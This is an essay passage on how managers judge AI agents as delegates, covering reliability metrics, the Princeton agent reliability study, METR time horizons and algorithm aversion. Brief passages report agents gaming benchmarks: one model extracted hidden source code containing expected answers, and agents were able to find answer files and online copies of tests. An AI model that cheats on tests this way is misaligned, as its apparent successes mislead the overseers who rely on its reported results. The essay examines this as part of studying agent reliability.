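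Early evidence on whether machines reduce contact between people is limited. *Unintended Impacts of Collaborative Robots on Social Relations at Work* draws on interviews at a mechanical workshop, a university laboratory and an amusement park's restaurants in Sweden. The robots at first brought enthusiasm and relief from physical strain, but later contributed to more intense work and fewer chances for spontaneous conversation. Three workplaces are too few to show how common this is, and robots that carry things may affect people differently from software that reads contracts.

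Bieber and Unruh propose the Principle of Strict Priority of Human Collegial Relationships for governments and industry bodies. Under this principle, policy makers should give strict priority to people's opportunities for good relationships with human colleagues when they consider how a policy affects working relationships. If a warehouse brings in talking robots, for instance, better company from the robots can't make up for less contact between workers.

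According to Bieber and Unruh's (2025) response to him, *Debating the Priority of Human Collegial Relationships*, Nicholas Carroll objected that the principle guides action too little to be a plausible governance principle, and he proposed an amended version. His objection is understandable, because a government could let the warehouse replace all its staff to save money without breaking the principle, so long as it didn't count the robots' friendliness as compensation. In their first article, Bieber and Unruh had presented the principle as modest, a rule about how to weigh certain considerations and not about which policy to choose. It does rule out the tempting argument that workers lose no companionship when AI systems replace their colleagues. But a firm can't use it to work out how much companionship is worth in money, and most real decisions will depend on that.

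### Whether people collaborate with what they design

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object to describing work with AI systems as collaboration. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), they argue that collaboration assumes two parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action or moral responsibility. A machine may have a good deal of freedom in how it pursues its goals, but at least one human being always chooses those goals.

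Employees have aims of their own outside the job, even though their employer chooses their goals within it. The contract reviewer didn't decide that the firm should avoid unlimited liability, but her own aims give her reasons to take the job, argue about it or leave. An AI agent's operator sets all of its goals, so there is no separate party for the manager to reach an agreement with.

Evans and colleagues add that the person who chooses the machine's goals may have different interests from the person working beside it. Most workers' AI "co-workers" will belong to their employer, which makes them an extension of capital rather than labour. Suppose the manager complains to a human colleague about the new bonus scheme. The colleague might repeat it, but she is on the same scheme and has reasons to keep quiet. If the manager complains to the agent instead, the firm may be able to read every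 word. Calling the agent a colleague could therefore mislead the manager about whose interests it serves, even if it behaves impeccably.

These objections count against treating an agent as a peer. They matter less to the narrower question of whether the manager can delegate contracts to it as she would to a colleague. To answer that, she needs to know whether it does the things that make a colleague easy to delegate to.

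### How a colleague earns more freedom

A manager expects a contract reviewer to do more than finish reviews. The reviewer should ask when an instruction is unclear. If she realises on Thursday that she misread Monday's contract, she should say so before anyone signs it. Once the manager has told her that the firm never accepts renewal periods longer than a year, she shouldn't need to be told again. As the reviewer keeps meeting these expectations, the manager gives her harder contracts and checks fewer of them.

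Andrew Grove, who ran the chip maker Intel, argued in *High Output Management* (1983) that the right amount of supervision depends on an employee's "task-relevant maturity", a mixture of experience, training and readiness to take responsibility for a particular task. When it is low, the manager should say exactly what to do, when and how. As it rises, she should move to discussion and support, and eventually just agree on objectives and monitor progress. Maturity depends on the task as well as the person. Grove gives the example of a successful sales manager who was as capable as ever after moving to run part of a factory, but struggled because the work was new to him.

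Grove's scheme fits an AI agent quite well at any one moment. The manager might let the agent handle standard supply contracts almost alone but give it a detailed checklist for joint ventures. However, Grove assumed that maturity usually rises with practice, so close supervision early on reduces the need for it later. If an agent needs the same checklist in December as in January, the manager's early supervision hasn't had that effect.

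Ben Kuhn, a manager at the AI company Anthropic, explains why trust matters to growing organisations in *Trust as a bottleneck to growing teams quickly* (2024), an essay about human teams. He uses "trust" to mean confidence in how someone will do a particular job. Good employees try to build a mental model of what their manager would decide, so that they can stop asking. Until that model is good and the manager has checked that it is, she has to examine plans in detail, and the employee has to spend time making the work easy to inspect. Kuhn didn't fully trust two new managers to plan their teams' work when they had just joined, and he thought this was appropriate. Two months later they were doing well.

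Agents have some of these habits, and designers can build in others. A manager can instruct an agent to ask before it does anything irreversible, but the instruction works only as well as the agent can tell when it is likely to fail. It is harder to get an agent to admit a mistake after the work is done. A colleague may think again about Monday's contract later in the week, whereas an agent that has finished a job does nothing more about it unless someone starts it again. But if the firm discovers in June that a certain indemnity clause is dangerous, the agent can reread all three hundred contracts since January overnight, a job few colleagues would welcome.

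### Learning from correction

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that AI systems lack the most valuable of these habits. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he argued that people are useful at work more because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice than because of their raw intelligence. He had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his production work, such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. The tools were passable from the start, but he couldn't teach them his preferences as he would have taught an employee.

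Patel thought that refining an AI system's written instructions was much like teaching the saxophone to a succession of children. Normally a child tries, hears how it sounds and adjusts. In Patel's analogy, the teacher instead sends each child away after one mistake and writes notes on what went wrong, and a new child reads the notes and tries to play the piece without any practice. This wouldn't work, however good the notes were.

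A person who learns can make fewer errors over a year than a tool that starts out more accurate. Suppose she does 100 tasks a month, gets 20% wrong in the first month and halves that rate every month. She makes 20 errors, then 10, then 5, and so on, for a total of about 40 in a year. A tool that does the same number of tasks and always gets 10% wrong makes half as many errors as she does in the first month, but 120 over the year, about three times her total.

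After three months she has made 35 errors and the tool has made 30. Her total becomes lower than the tool's only in the fourth month. If the firm replaced its reviewer every three months, it would have 140 errors a year and would do better with the tool.

The halving is also generous, because it implies that by December she makes about one error in 10,000 tasks, which is hard to believe of anyone reading contracts. Other assumptions give quite different totals.

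| Who does the work | Errors in month 1 | Errors in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Person, error rate halves monthly | 20 | 40 |
| Person, halves monthly but never falls below 5% | 20 | 80 |
| Person, falls by a tenth monthly | 20 | 144 |
| Tool, fixed at 10% | 10 | 120 |
| Tool, falls by a tenth monthly | 10 | 72 |

The person must cut her error rate by about 14% a month to make fewer errors than the fixed tool over a year. The last row matters most for current agents. A tool that improves only slowly makes fewer errors over the year than a person who learns quickly but levels off at 5%. The manager therefore needs to estimate how often each delegate fails now and how fast that rate changes with correction.

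It is no longer safe to assume that an AI agent's error rate is fixed. By the end of 2025, both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude could carry information between conversations, and developers now routinely give agents files of standing instructions and past corrections. In late 2026, a manager can expect a well-designed agent to retain a rule such as "no renewals over a year". The correction is usually stored as text that the agent reads later, and the underlying model doesn't change. Patel's analogy is about this arrangement, so the question is how much such notes can improve an agent's work.

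An AI system can sometimes learn from experience without any change to the model itself. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) gave AI models a file of notes to update as they worked through a series of problems. On a puzzle that involves combining four numbers to make 24, GPT-4o's success rate rose from about 10% to 99% because it found a short program that solved the puzzle and kept reusing it.

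The puzzle is also close to an ideal case because one method solves every instance. Contract review is more mixed. The rule about renewals fits in a sentence, and an agent that has it on file may apply it more consistently than a tired colleague. But the next contract might have no renewal clause and instead extend automatically whenever the firm places an order. A colleague who understood why the manager disliked long renewals would probably flag it. An agent might too, if its model is good enough to recognize the reason for the rule, or it might follow the rule's wording and approve the contract. Other lessons are hard to write down, such as a sense of which of the firm's demands a particular supplier will accept.

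Most published scores don't measure how well this works. GDPval, for example, consists of separate tasks, so its results don't show whether a model would do better on its hundredth contract for the same firm than on its first. The manager could find out by correcting the agent's mistakes for a month, then giving it new contracts that raise the same issues in different words, once with its notes and once without. If the notes help with these unfamiliar versions, the agent has one of the main abilities Patel found missing. If they help only when the wording matches, she has a tool that follows a long checklist.

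The firm can also copy an agent's notes to fifty other agents in a minute, which it can't do with a colleague's experience, and it doesn't lose the notes when an employee leaves for a competitor. Patel himself expected AI systems that could really learn on the job to become enormously powerful because every copy could benefit from what the others had learned.

### When an update changes the tool

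AI agents also improve when the vendor replaces the model. An update may remove errors that months of correction didn't fix, but it can add new ones.

People who work with an AI system learn where it goes wrong and override it there. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed through experiments with systems much simpler than today's agents that an update could make the system more accurate but the team less accurate, if it introduced errors where people had learned to rely on the system. They proposed measuring an update's compatibility, meaning the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

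Suppose the manager's agent gets 90 of 100 contracts right, and its ten mistakes are all in the ten contracts under German law. She has noticed this and sends German contracts to a lawyer in Munich, who gets them right, so no mistakes reach the board. The vendor then updates the model, and the new version gets all the German contracts right but misreads five software licences that the old one read correctly. Its score has risen from 90 to 95. The manager still sends the German contracts to Munich and doesn't have the licences checked, so five mistakes now reach the board. The new version gets 85 of the 90 contracts that the old one got right, a compatibility of about 94%.

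Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors more heavily during training, as Bansal and colleagues proposed, though this may reduce accuracy somewhat. The manager can also protect herself by treating an updated agent as Grove would treat the sales manager in the factory. She should keep a set of contracts with known answers, run both versions on them before switching, and look closely at any that only the old version got right. In this example, she would find the five licences and could send contracts of that kind to a lawyer instead. But she can do this only if the vendor tells her about an update in advance and leaves the old version running long enough for her to compare the two.

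## Whether inconsistency matters when the average is high

The manager could work around her old agent because all ten of its mistakes were in German contracts. If the mistakes had been random, the agent would still have scored 90, but she wouldn't have known which contracts to send to Munich. An expected-results theorist can agree that the pattern helped her. The dispute is about how often such a pattern matters when the average stays the same, and whether it ever matters for reasons other than cost.

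### Two agents that get 90% right

Suppose the firm's contracts come in ten equally common kinds. A steady agent always gets nine kinds right and the tenth wrong. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of getting any contract right, whatever its kind. Over a year, both get about 90% of contracts right.

If each agent is given the same ten contracts, one of each kind, eight times, the steady agent gets the same nine right every time. The erratic agent has only a 0.9⁸, or 0.43, probability of getting any given contract right all eight times, so on average it does so for about four of the ten.

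Researchers who test AI agents call the chance that all of k attempts succeed pass^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds pass@k.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one success in eight (pass@8) | 90% | almost 100% |
| Eight successes in eight (pass^8) | 90% | 43% |

A mathematician looking for a proof may care mostly about pass@k, because she can discard seven bad attempts if the eighth is good. But an airline that handles the same refund request eight times a day needs a high pass^k.

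Once the manager knows which kind of contract the steady agent gets wrong, she can send those contracts to a lawyer and use the other nine tenths of the reviews without checking them. Any of the erratic agent's reviews might be wrong, so she must either check them all, which takes the hours worked out earlier, or accept that one in ten is wrong.

This depends on whether she can recognise the weak kind before the review. She can easily spot a German contract, but finding contradictory definitions is part of the review.

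She also needs good evidence that the agent is steady. Eight correct reviews of one kind are weak evidence, because the erratic agent would manage that 43% of the time. It would get eight out of eight right on all nine kinds, or 72 correct reviews, only about once in 2,000 tries. But an agent that was right 99% of the time on those nine kinds would do so almost half the time. So the test can rule out a 10% failure rate without showing that the rate is zero.

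### When each step depends on the last

Suppose the agent reviews a contract, copies the terms into a database, sets up the payments, schedules the renewal warnings and so on, for twenty steps in all, and a mistake at any step ruins the job. If the erratic agent has a 90% chance of success at each step, it has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finishing the whole job correctly. To finish nine jobs in ten correctly, it would need to succeed at about 99.5% of steps.

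The steady agent does no better at first. If each step is equally likely to be any of the ten kinds, the chance that a twenty-step job includes none of the tenth kind is also 0.9²⁰. But the manager can see from the plan which jobs include a step of that kind and give the step to a person, and then every job succeeds. She can't do the same with the erratic agent, because it could fail at any step.

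If the erratic agent caught every failed step and retried it once, with the same chance of success, it would complete 99% of steps and about 82% of long jobs. So the 12% figure applies to work in which mistakes go unnoticed or can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account.

### When only the average counts

Most office work isn't a chain of twenty fragile steps. Suppose the firm wants 10,000 old emails sorted by subject, and anyone who comes across a misfiled one can move it in half a minute. If the ten kinds are equally common, the steady agent misfiles 1,000. The erratic agent will nearly always misfile between 940 and 1,060. The firm has no reason to pay extra for consistency here, because the mistakes are small and independent, and each takes the same time to fix.

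The erratic agent could even be safer. If the kind of email the steady agent always fails on grows from 10% to 30% of the total next year, the steady agent's success rate drops to 70%, while the erratic agent's stays at 90%.

Random mistakes are also easier to outvote. If the manager runs the erratic agent three times on a yes-or-no question and takes the majority answer, the answer is right when all three runs are right or exactly two are:

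0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

A majority vote among five runs raises the erratic agent's accuracy to 99.1%. Voting leaves the steady agent at 90%, because it always gives the same wrong answer on the tenth kind. If running the software is cheap and the manager doesn't know where the steady agent's weaknesses are, she should prefer the erratic agent and a vote. Voting among five runs at every step would let the erratic agent finish 84% of the twenty-step jobs.

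Real agents are probably somewhere between the two, in which case voting may not improve the average. For example, an agent might always get eight of the ten kinds of question right, the ninth right 70% of the time and the tenth right 30% of the time, for an average of 90%. Taking the majority of three runs raises the ninth to 78.4% but lowers the tenth to 21.6%, so the average is still 90%. Voting makes the agent give its more common answer to each kind of question even more often, including when that answer is wrong.

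The manager also has to take any vote before the agent acts. She can ask it three times whether to pay an invoice and go with the majority answer, but if she lets it pay the invoice three times, she has made two duplicate payments.

Inconsistency can be unfair as well as expensive. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves the same refund request three times and denies it twice. In a similar real case, New York City's government chatbot gave different and incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked the same question, according to Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026).

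If the airline's policy entitles all five customers to a refund, an agent that denied every request would do more total harm than the erratic one. But the two customers whom the erratic agent turned down can also complain that the other three got their money. An expected-results theorist can count this complaint in the total harm, as lawsuits and lost goodwill. Someone who thinks an airline owes its customers equal treatment will say the unequal treatment is wrong even if the customers never found out about it. This is the best argument that inconsistency is a defect in its own right, and it applies much more to decisions about people than to sorting emails.

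### Measuring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures of reliability that don't simply rise with the success rate. For consistency, they run an agent several times on the same task and calculate the share of runs that succeed, p. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

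A task's score is 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. An agent's score is the average over all tasks. Based on their true success rates, the steady agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. The score equals twice the probability that two runs of a task agree, minus 1. Two runs of the erratic agent agree 82% of the time, and 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64. The airline's refund agent, with p = 0.6, scores 0.04.

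A consistency score means little without the success rate, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. On the leaderboard in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which presents the study's results, the least accurate agent gets 16.7% of tasks right and scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while another agent gets 79.1% right and scores 0.81.

The first version of the study mistakenly calculated this measure with a variance formula meant for estimating a larger population from a small sample. For pass-or-fail results, this made the ratio too large, and the score fell to zero for every task with both passes and failures. An agent that succeeded in four runs out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded in three. With the corrected formula, those two results score 0.36 and 0.04. Over five runs per task, the erratic agent would average 0.59 under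 the old formula and 0.71 under the new one. The new figure is above 0.64 because a few runs can make an agent look more consistent than it is.

The mistake matters for anyone who quotes the early results. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's plain-language account of the first version, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. On the tracker's corrected leaderboard, the scores run from 0.55 to 0.87.

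Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent takes the same actions in each run, whether it takes them in the same order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An average success rate doesn't measure any of this. They describe an agent that uses 1,000 tokens, the units of text that vendors charge for, on one run and 50,000 on an identical request. Both runs might succeed, but the firm couldn't budget for them.

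### Measuring robustness, predictability and safety

Customers phrase the same request in hundreds of ways, but a test usually includes only one. To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues change something that shouldn't affect success and divide the new success rate by the old one, capping the result at 1. If an agent gets 90% of tasks right with the original instructions and 72% with reworded ones, its robustness to wording is 0.8. The published average would still be 90%, and only staff at the firm using the agent would find out that it handles "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan."

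Predictability matters especially for the erratic agent. If its confidence dropped whenever it was about to get a contract wrong, the manager could check only those reviews, and the agent would be as easy to use as the steady one. Calibration alone doesn't show the manager which reviews to check. If the erratic agent reported 90% confidence in every review, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 90% of its reviews are right, but the manager couldn't tell which ones were likely to be wrong.

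The manager also needs what Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent whose confidence is always far too high may still be more confident when it is right. The manager can then ignore the exact scores and check the half of its reviews with the lowest confidence.

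Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately from their overall reliability score, because agents with the same success rate can cause different amounts of harm. Two agents that file documents might each succeed 80% of the time, but one fails by putting a document in the wrong folder, while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. No firm would regard them as interchangeable. To score safety, Rabanser and colleagues weight breaches of rules at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to severity and count only the worst one in each task.

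### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to customers, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

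Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, the researchers set "temperature", which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, to zero. The outcomes still varied because of factors such as rounding in the computer's arithmetic and the load on shared servers. The researchers then tried five rewordings of each task, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of data, such as how dates were written. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

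Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools and actions may make consistent behaviour easier, while GAIA's open-ended tasks leave more ways to go wrong.

Reliability improved in some respects more than others:

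- Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but to take them in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of approaching a task.
- Most agents coped well with failed tools and changed data formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a completely different web search.
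- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did especially well. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.
- Recent models broke far fewer rules. The most common breach on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The discrimination finding is the most worrying for a manager who wants to check only the doubtful reviews. On the Princeton University leaderboard, the most accurate agent gets 80.0% of tasks right but scores only 0.54 for discrimination, so its confidence is almost useless for finding its mistakes. The best discrimination score on the leaderboard is 0.75.

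The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to Princeton University, all four were clearly more accurate than earlier models, but their reliability did not rise at nearly the same rate. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

The researchers also blocked three ways agents could get GAIA's answers: a file that contained the correct answer alongside the question, a folder name that revealed which benchmark it was, and websites with copies of the test. This mattered for both scores because an agent that looks up the answer can be accurate and consistent without being able to do the work.

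### Whether real agents are steady or erratic

The leaderboard suggests that current agents are closer to the steady agent than talk of inconsistency implies. The agent with 80.0% accuracy scores 0.85 for outcome consistency. If it had an 80% chance of success on every task, its score over five runs would be about 0.5. So most of its failures must come from tasks it usually fails, and repeating a test would expose many of its weak spots.

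The manager needs to predict whether the agent will fail on the next contract, which it has never seen. A list of failed test questions helps her do this only if they have something in common that she can recognise, as they did in the German example. If the agent always misreads contracts 17 and 62 for no reason that anyone can find, it is consistent, but she still can't predict where it will fail next.

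Agents with similar accuracy can also suit different work. Two agents on the leaderboard get 50.3% and 49.9% of tasks right. The first scores 0.55 for consistency and 0.64 for discrimination, and the second scores 0.67 and 0.57. A manager who repeats the same few tasks might prefer the second because it is more consistent, while one who checks doubtful results might do better with the first because its confidence is more informative.

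The study's limits make such close comparisons risky. With only 26 airline tasks, one task changes the score by almost four percentage points. Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and they acknowledge that another could give quite different results. They used an older AI model, GPT-4o, to judge whether agents broke the rules. They also think setting the temperature to zero may have made agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. Neither benchmark includes a task much like a contract review.

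Stronger models have come out since, but the evidence about them concerns the quality of their work more than its consistency. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute. None met the institute's standard for an employee, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities, so a high place on a capability index doesn't guarantee acceptable work. We can't infer from these failures that the models are erratic, because an agent can also fall below a standard consistently.

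### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

An agent that is always right is also consistent, and can truthfully report complete confidence. So perhaps developers should just keep raising accuracy and expect reliability to follow.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only as accuracy approaches 100%. Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. Meanwhile, two agents with the same accuracy can need very different handling, as the steady and erratic agents do.

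The objection is stronger than that reply allows, because fewer failures leave less room for inconsistency, even well before accuracy reaches 100%. For a given average, the consistency score is lowest when the failures are spread evenly over all tasks, so an agent with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64, and one with 99% accuracy can't score below about 0.96.

Whether a high average is good enough depends on the work. If any mistake ruins the job, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time fails about 18% of twenty-step jobs, compared with 2% at 99.9%. Rabanser and colleagues think that in high-stakes work without human supervision, unpredictable failures matter until accuracy is somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level.

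The study acknowledges that if reliability kept rising in a straight line at its recent rate, it would reach 100% in about three years. It predicts instead that going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so on. That is a reasonable guess based on other kinds of engineering, but the study doesn't test it. For tasks like sorting emails, where no single mistake is serious, the objection is already right.

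### How long a task an agent can finish

The twenty-step example suggests that agents should fail more often on longer tasks. METR, a research group that tests AI models, measures this with time horizons. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to do it, so the model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

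METR tests each model on a set of mostly software tasks with known human completion times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that each model attempts each task about eight times, and that METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time horizons are points on that curve.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A headline about hour-long tasks therefore described tasks that the model failed half the time. Someone who needed it to succeed four times in five could only give it tasks of up to about 15 minutes.

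The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a simple explanation. Suppose that for every minute of a task, measured in human time, the agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Its chance of getting through t minutes then shrinks like a radioactive sample. If T is the 50% horizon,

chance of success = 0.5^(t/T).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of doing Monday's work correctly has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the 80% horizon, set the chance to 0.8 and take logarithms:

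t/T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322.

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted 80% horizon is 19 minutes, compared with METR's 15. Ord considered this close enough given the noise.

If this is right, agents become highly reliable at tasks of a given length well after they first succeed at them. At the time, horizons were doubling every seven months. Ord calculated that, on that trend, agents would take about a year to go from a 50% success rate on a task to 80%, and about four years to go from 50% to 99%. Faster doubling would shorten both delays in proportion.

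### Why the simple model fails

Ord's model treats every agent as erratic, with a failure equally likely at any moment. He noticed early on that people don't fit it. In METR's data, people succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks, which under the model implies a 6.25% success rate on twelve-hour tasks, but they managed over 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, though the same pattern could also come from combining skilled and less skilled people in one graph.

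AI agents turned out not to fit the model either. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added one number, k, to the formula:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/T)^k).

If k is 1, the formula is Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.37, the formula gives people a 22% success rate on the twelve-hour tasks, which fits what METR observed.

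The risk of failure can fall over time even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. If some tasks are harder than others, the hard ones cause failures early, and only attempts at easier ones are still going later. Suppose an agent always completes half of all one-hour tasks and always fails the rest. Its 50% horizon could be an hour, but if the tasks it can do are no riskier when they are twice as long, it would also complete half of all two-hour tasks. An erratic agent with the same horizon would complete a quarter of them. A horizon alone therefore doesn't show whether an agent has a 50% chance at every task of that length or is certain to complete half of them.

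The choice of formula matters most at the success rates businesses need. Here is what each formula predicts for an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Chance of success | Longest task, constant risk (k = 1) | Longest task, falling risk (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

If the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, an agent is more likely to complete tasks longer than its 50% horizon. Its chance of completing 32 hours of work is 35%, compared with 25% if the risk is constant. But the horizons for high success rates are much shorter. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability.

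Claude Mythos Preview offers a rough test of whether the risk of failure is constant. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives its 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, and an unconfirmed figure puts its 80% horizon at about 3.1 hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then at most about 0.19, well below Ord's original 0.32 and closer to the 0.15 that follows from k = 0.6. This is weak evidence against a constant risk, since only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more.

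Measurements near the top of the range are generally uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treats attempts to cheat. METR (2026) found that this model cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code containing the expected answer. A manager who saw only the success rate would count these attempts as successes, but the same behaviour in her office might produce a review that passes every automatic test and misses the clause.

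Mistakes also matter less in METR's tasks than in most delegated work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and cites METR's own acknowledgement that a computer scores all of them and that few penalise mistakes. An agent that deletes the wrong file in such a test can often restore it, but it can't take back the wrong contract once it has sent it to a supplier. A manager should therefore expect the time horizon for that kind of work to be shorter than the one METR measures.

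## What one error tells you about a person and about a tool

Testing an agent's reliability takes hundreds of runs, but managers often form a view on much less evidence. Suppose that in the first week a new delegate approves a supply contract whose first page states in bold that it renews automatically every three years. Anyone who read the page would have noticed. The manager now doubts her plan to give the delegate a difficult merger agreement next.

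A mistake on an easy task is evidence about the delegate, even if people overreact when a machine makes it, as some psychologists think. How much the mistake reveals depends on whether a delegate that fails at easy work also tends to fail at hard work.

### Giving up on the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. In three of them, participants played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real MBA students had done compared with their classmates. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. Some participants first saw the model's forecasts alongside the right answers, some saw the human's, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose which forecasts would determine their bonus.

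The model was more accurate than the human in all five studies, yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to bet on it. In three of the four studies that tested this, the drop was statistically significant even among people who had seen the model beat the human. Seeing the human's larger errors did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. In one study the human was a stranger, so vanity can't fully explain the result.

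Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who shrugs off a bad detour she chose herself, but who might stop using her satnav if it had suggested the same detour.

### Whether the participants were being unreasonable

Some loss of confidence in the model was justified once people saw its results. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected it to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6. But the same people expected to get 17 right themselves, and participants actually got about 2. Those who saw their own results predicted fewer perfect answers for themselves, yet their general confidence in their forecasts barely changed.

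The choice of forecaster is harder to defend. In the airline task, the model was off by about four places on average and the participants by about eight, and those who saw both had ten direct comparisons. The MBA results were less clear. The model was off by 23 percentiles and the participants by 27, so after fifteen forecasts someone might reasonably wonder whether the model's lead was luck. That doubt would justify caring less about which one to use, but not preferring the one with the worse record. Even so, most people who were equally confident in both bet on the human.

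Participants also thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. This would be a good reason to forgive a colleague in an office, but nobody in the experiments received feedback during the forecasts that counted, so the human forecaster could not learn from new mistakes.

The bias seems real, though it wasn't always large. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts. Among them, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had seen it perform and make mistakes.

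In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. They also performed better as a result. Their changes didn't have to improve the algorithm's forecasts, because people who couldn't make changes often relied on their own forecasts, which were worse. The manager may likewise find an agent easier to accept if she can edit its reviews. But feeling in control could also keep her using an agent she should replace.

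### People who prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite preference. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make estimates, such as how popular a song would become, and then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

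The two sets of findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons say that people are content to use an algorithm until they practise with it and see it make mistakes (*Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, Knowledge at Wharton).

The kind of task matters too. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations for books, films and jokes to a computer's. In "AI Aversion or Appreciation?" (2025), Xin Qin and colleagues combined 163 studies covering about 82,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a person and thought the task didn't call for individual treatment. Otherwise they tended to prefer a person.

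Recent studies haven't settled the matter. In one experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human but agreed with it just as often, so their decisions alone would have shown no aversion. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, a 2026 paper on computer security, cites evidence that expertise can reduce aversion or even reverse it, whereas the professionals Logg and colleagues studied were the more sceptical group.

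The manager therefore has to consider what this particular mistake shows. She can't correct her reaction by assuming that she, like everyone else, is prejudiced against machines.

### Why easy mistakes do the most damage

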